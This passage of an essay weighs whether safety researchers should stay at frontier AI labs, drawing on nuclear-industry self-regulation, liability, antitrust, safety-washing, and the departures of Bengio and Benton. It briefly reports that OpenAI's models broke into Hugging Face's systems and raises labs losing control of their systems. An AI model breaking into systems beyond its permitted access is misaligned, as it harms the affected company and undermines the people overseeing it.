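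Government penalties are also more likely than they used to be. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of release, citing national security. But the department issued that order under export controls, with no link to regular inspections, so a good assessment alone would not protect a lab from a similar order.

Shared liability is the largest gap. Reddy explains that under the Price-Anderson Act, a US law on nuclear accidents, every operator must pay extra premiums after a major accident at anyone's plant, so each company has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* notes that INPO also rests on the premise that one accident could ruin them all.

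AI companies have much less to fear from a rival's accident. OpenAI released a new frontier model less than two months after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn. A careful lab might win customers from a careless one. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying the nuclear precedent to AI developers. Insurance can also give inspectors an incentive to be accurate. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that American car insurers pay for independent crash-safety ratings and want them to be accurate because the insurers pay the claims.

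Antitrust law is an obstacle to copying INPO's peer pressure. King and Lenox note that it often limits how far members of an industry can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, which should make it easier for them to watch each other, but they compete far more fiercely than regulated power companies did.

Another difference is that INPO works only on safety, which its former head, James Ellis, lists among the reasons for its success. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil companies and also lobbied on their behalf. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". Frontier labs also write their own safety frameworks while lobbying over the laws that might replace them.

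Insiders can provide inspectors, expertise and examples of good practice, but they cannot make one lab pay for another's accident or give a regulator the power to close a lab. If shared liability and the threat of closure made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) work, insiders' efforts will have limited effect until governments or insurers create those conditions for AI labs.

### Could insiders have made things worse?

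Safety staff can make a dangerous company look responsible. A lab with respected researchers, long system cards and a published framework finds it easier to hire people, raise money and reassure governments, even if it is building something it may not be able to control. Anthropic is especially open to this criticism, since people trusted it partly because of a promise it later dropped. One expert on the index's panel accused companies of "safety-washing", or promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences in the largest risks are marginal.

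The best defence of insiders is that they also supply much of the evidence against their employers. Hubinger and Marks publicly supported Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic, and most of what outsiders know about models' dangerous behaviour comes from reports that safety staff wrote. A lab without such people would disclose less and could probably still find investors, as xAI has. This is a good defence of employees who speak out, but a weaker one of those who keep their doubts private while their reputations help the company recruit.

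Another objection is that insiders made AI advance faster. At OpenAI, Amodei and several of his future Anthropic co-founders helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also worked on the 2020 scaling laws research, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and size. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped develop the training method based on human feedback that later made chatbots useful to the public, although they had pursued it partly as safety research. Anthropic then became a strong competitor to OpenAI. Critics think that without this research and competition, the world would have had years longer to prepare.

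Defenders usually answer that somebody else would have done the same. That is not very convincing for the early work, because Google had invented the transformer, the design these models are based on, and had ample computing power, yet it fully committed to chatbots only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The answer is much more convincing now, when several labs are only months apart. The objection therefore counts more against Anthropic's founders than against a safety researcher who joins a lab in 2026, unless that researcher's work mainly makes models easier to sell.

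Voluntary programmes can also persuade governments to leave an industry alone. The oil spill commission describes how American electric utilities resisted regulation of toxic coal ash and followed their own "Action Plan", and the federal environmental agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. From 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed" four years later, after the banks had failed to foresee the danger from falling house prices.

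AI companies' voluntary practices have not kept governments from regulating in the same way. California and New York turned some of them into law, but neither state ended up with a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Anthropic had pushed for a weaker bill in California, although the ban might have failed anyway. Insiders do not seem to have prevented regulation, but they may have made it milder.

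### Should insiders stay?

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, thinks many insiders should leave. In an October 2026 letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had played down warnings about AI for years because he needed to believe his work was harmless in order to keep doing it. He accepted that there are "real reasons to continue" at a lab, particularly access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough.

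Bengio noted that Altman's and Amodei's recent speeches to the UN Security Council were very similar to his own. He thought their companies did not act as if they had a choice about racing. He rejected the claim that each company must win because only it would use the technology morally. He also quoted Coxon's description of "a kind of fatalism" among colleagues who accept the race and just try to make their own work safe.

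He is also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work that month. Recruiting gives him an interest in the argument, but LawZero also gives people who leave AI companies somewhere to continue their research.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He doubted that governments would restrain AI while only the companies could see what was happening, and he hoped that independent checks would change the companies' incentives. Companies that agreed to hold back together would also need legal protection,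 because they currently risk breaking antitrust law.

Benton sympathised with his former colleagues' dilemma. Less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The case for staying depends on the first risk. Safety staff can test models before outsiders see them and argue about a release while it can still be changed. They can also do work that outsiders could not, such as coordinating Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks.

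An individual's impact at a lab is the difference between what that person achieves and what a replacement would achieve. Suppose a researcher finds ten serious flaws a year at a lab, and a replacement would find eight. By staying, the researcher adds two. If the same person could help METR find five that the lab would otherwise miss, leaving would do more good. But if the replacement would find only two, staying would be better because it would add eight. The calculation also changes if many people leave together, because the lab may be unable to replace them and the remaining staff may be less worried about safety.

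The two choices also support each other. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring because an Anthropic employee started the project. If every employee who wanted outside scrutiny left, assessors like Benton might find it harder to get access.

Better evidence would come from decisions in which safety conflicts with profit. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence because the company also had a commercial reason for it. Cases where safety staff stopped the launch of a product that was otherwise ready to sell would support staying at these companies, while cases where managers overruled them would support leaving. Outside assessors with enough access to Anthropic and OpenAI could count both.

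It would also help to know what happens after people leave. OpenAI lost the leaders of its Superalignment team in 2024, yet its index score was higher in summer 2026 than a year earlier. Others may have filled the gap, or the index may depend too much on documents to reflect the loss. It would be more informative to compare the years before and after the departures on testing time, computing power for safety research and serious flaws found after release. For people like Benton, the equivalent test is whether labs fix problems that METR reports after the labs' own safety teams missed them or failed to get them fixed.
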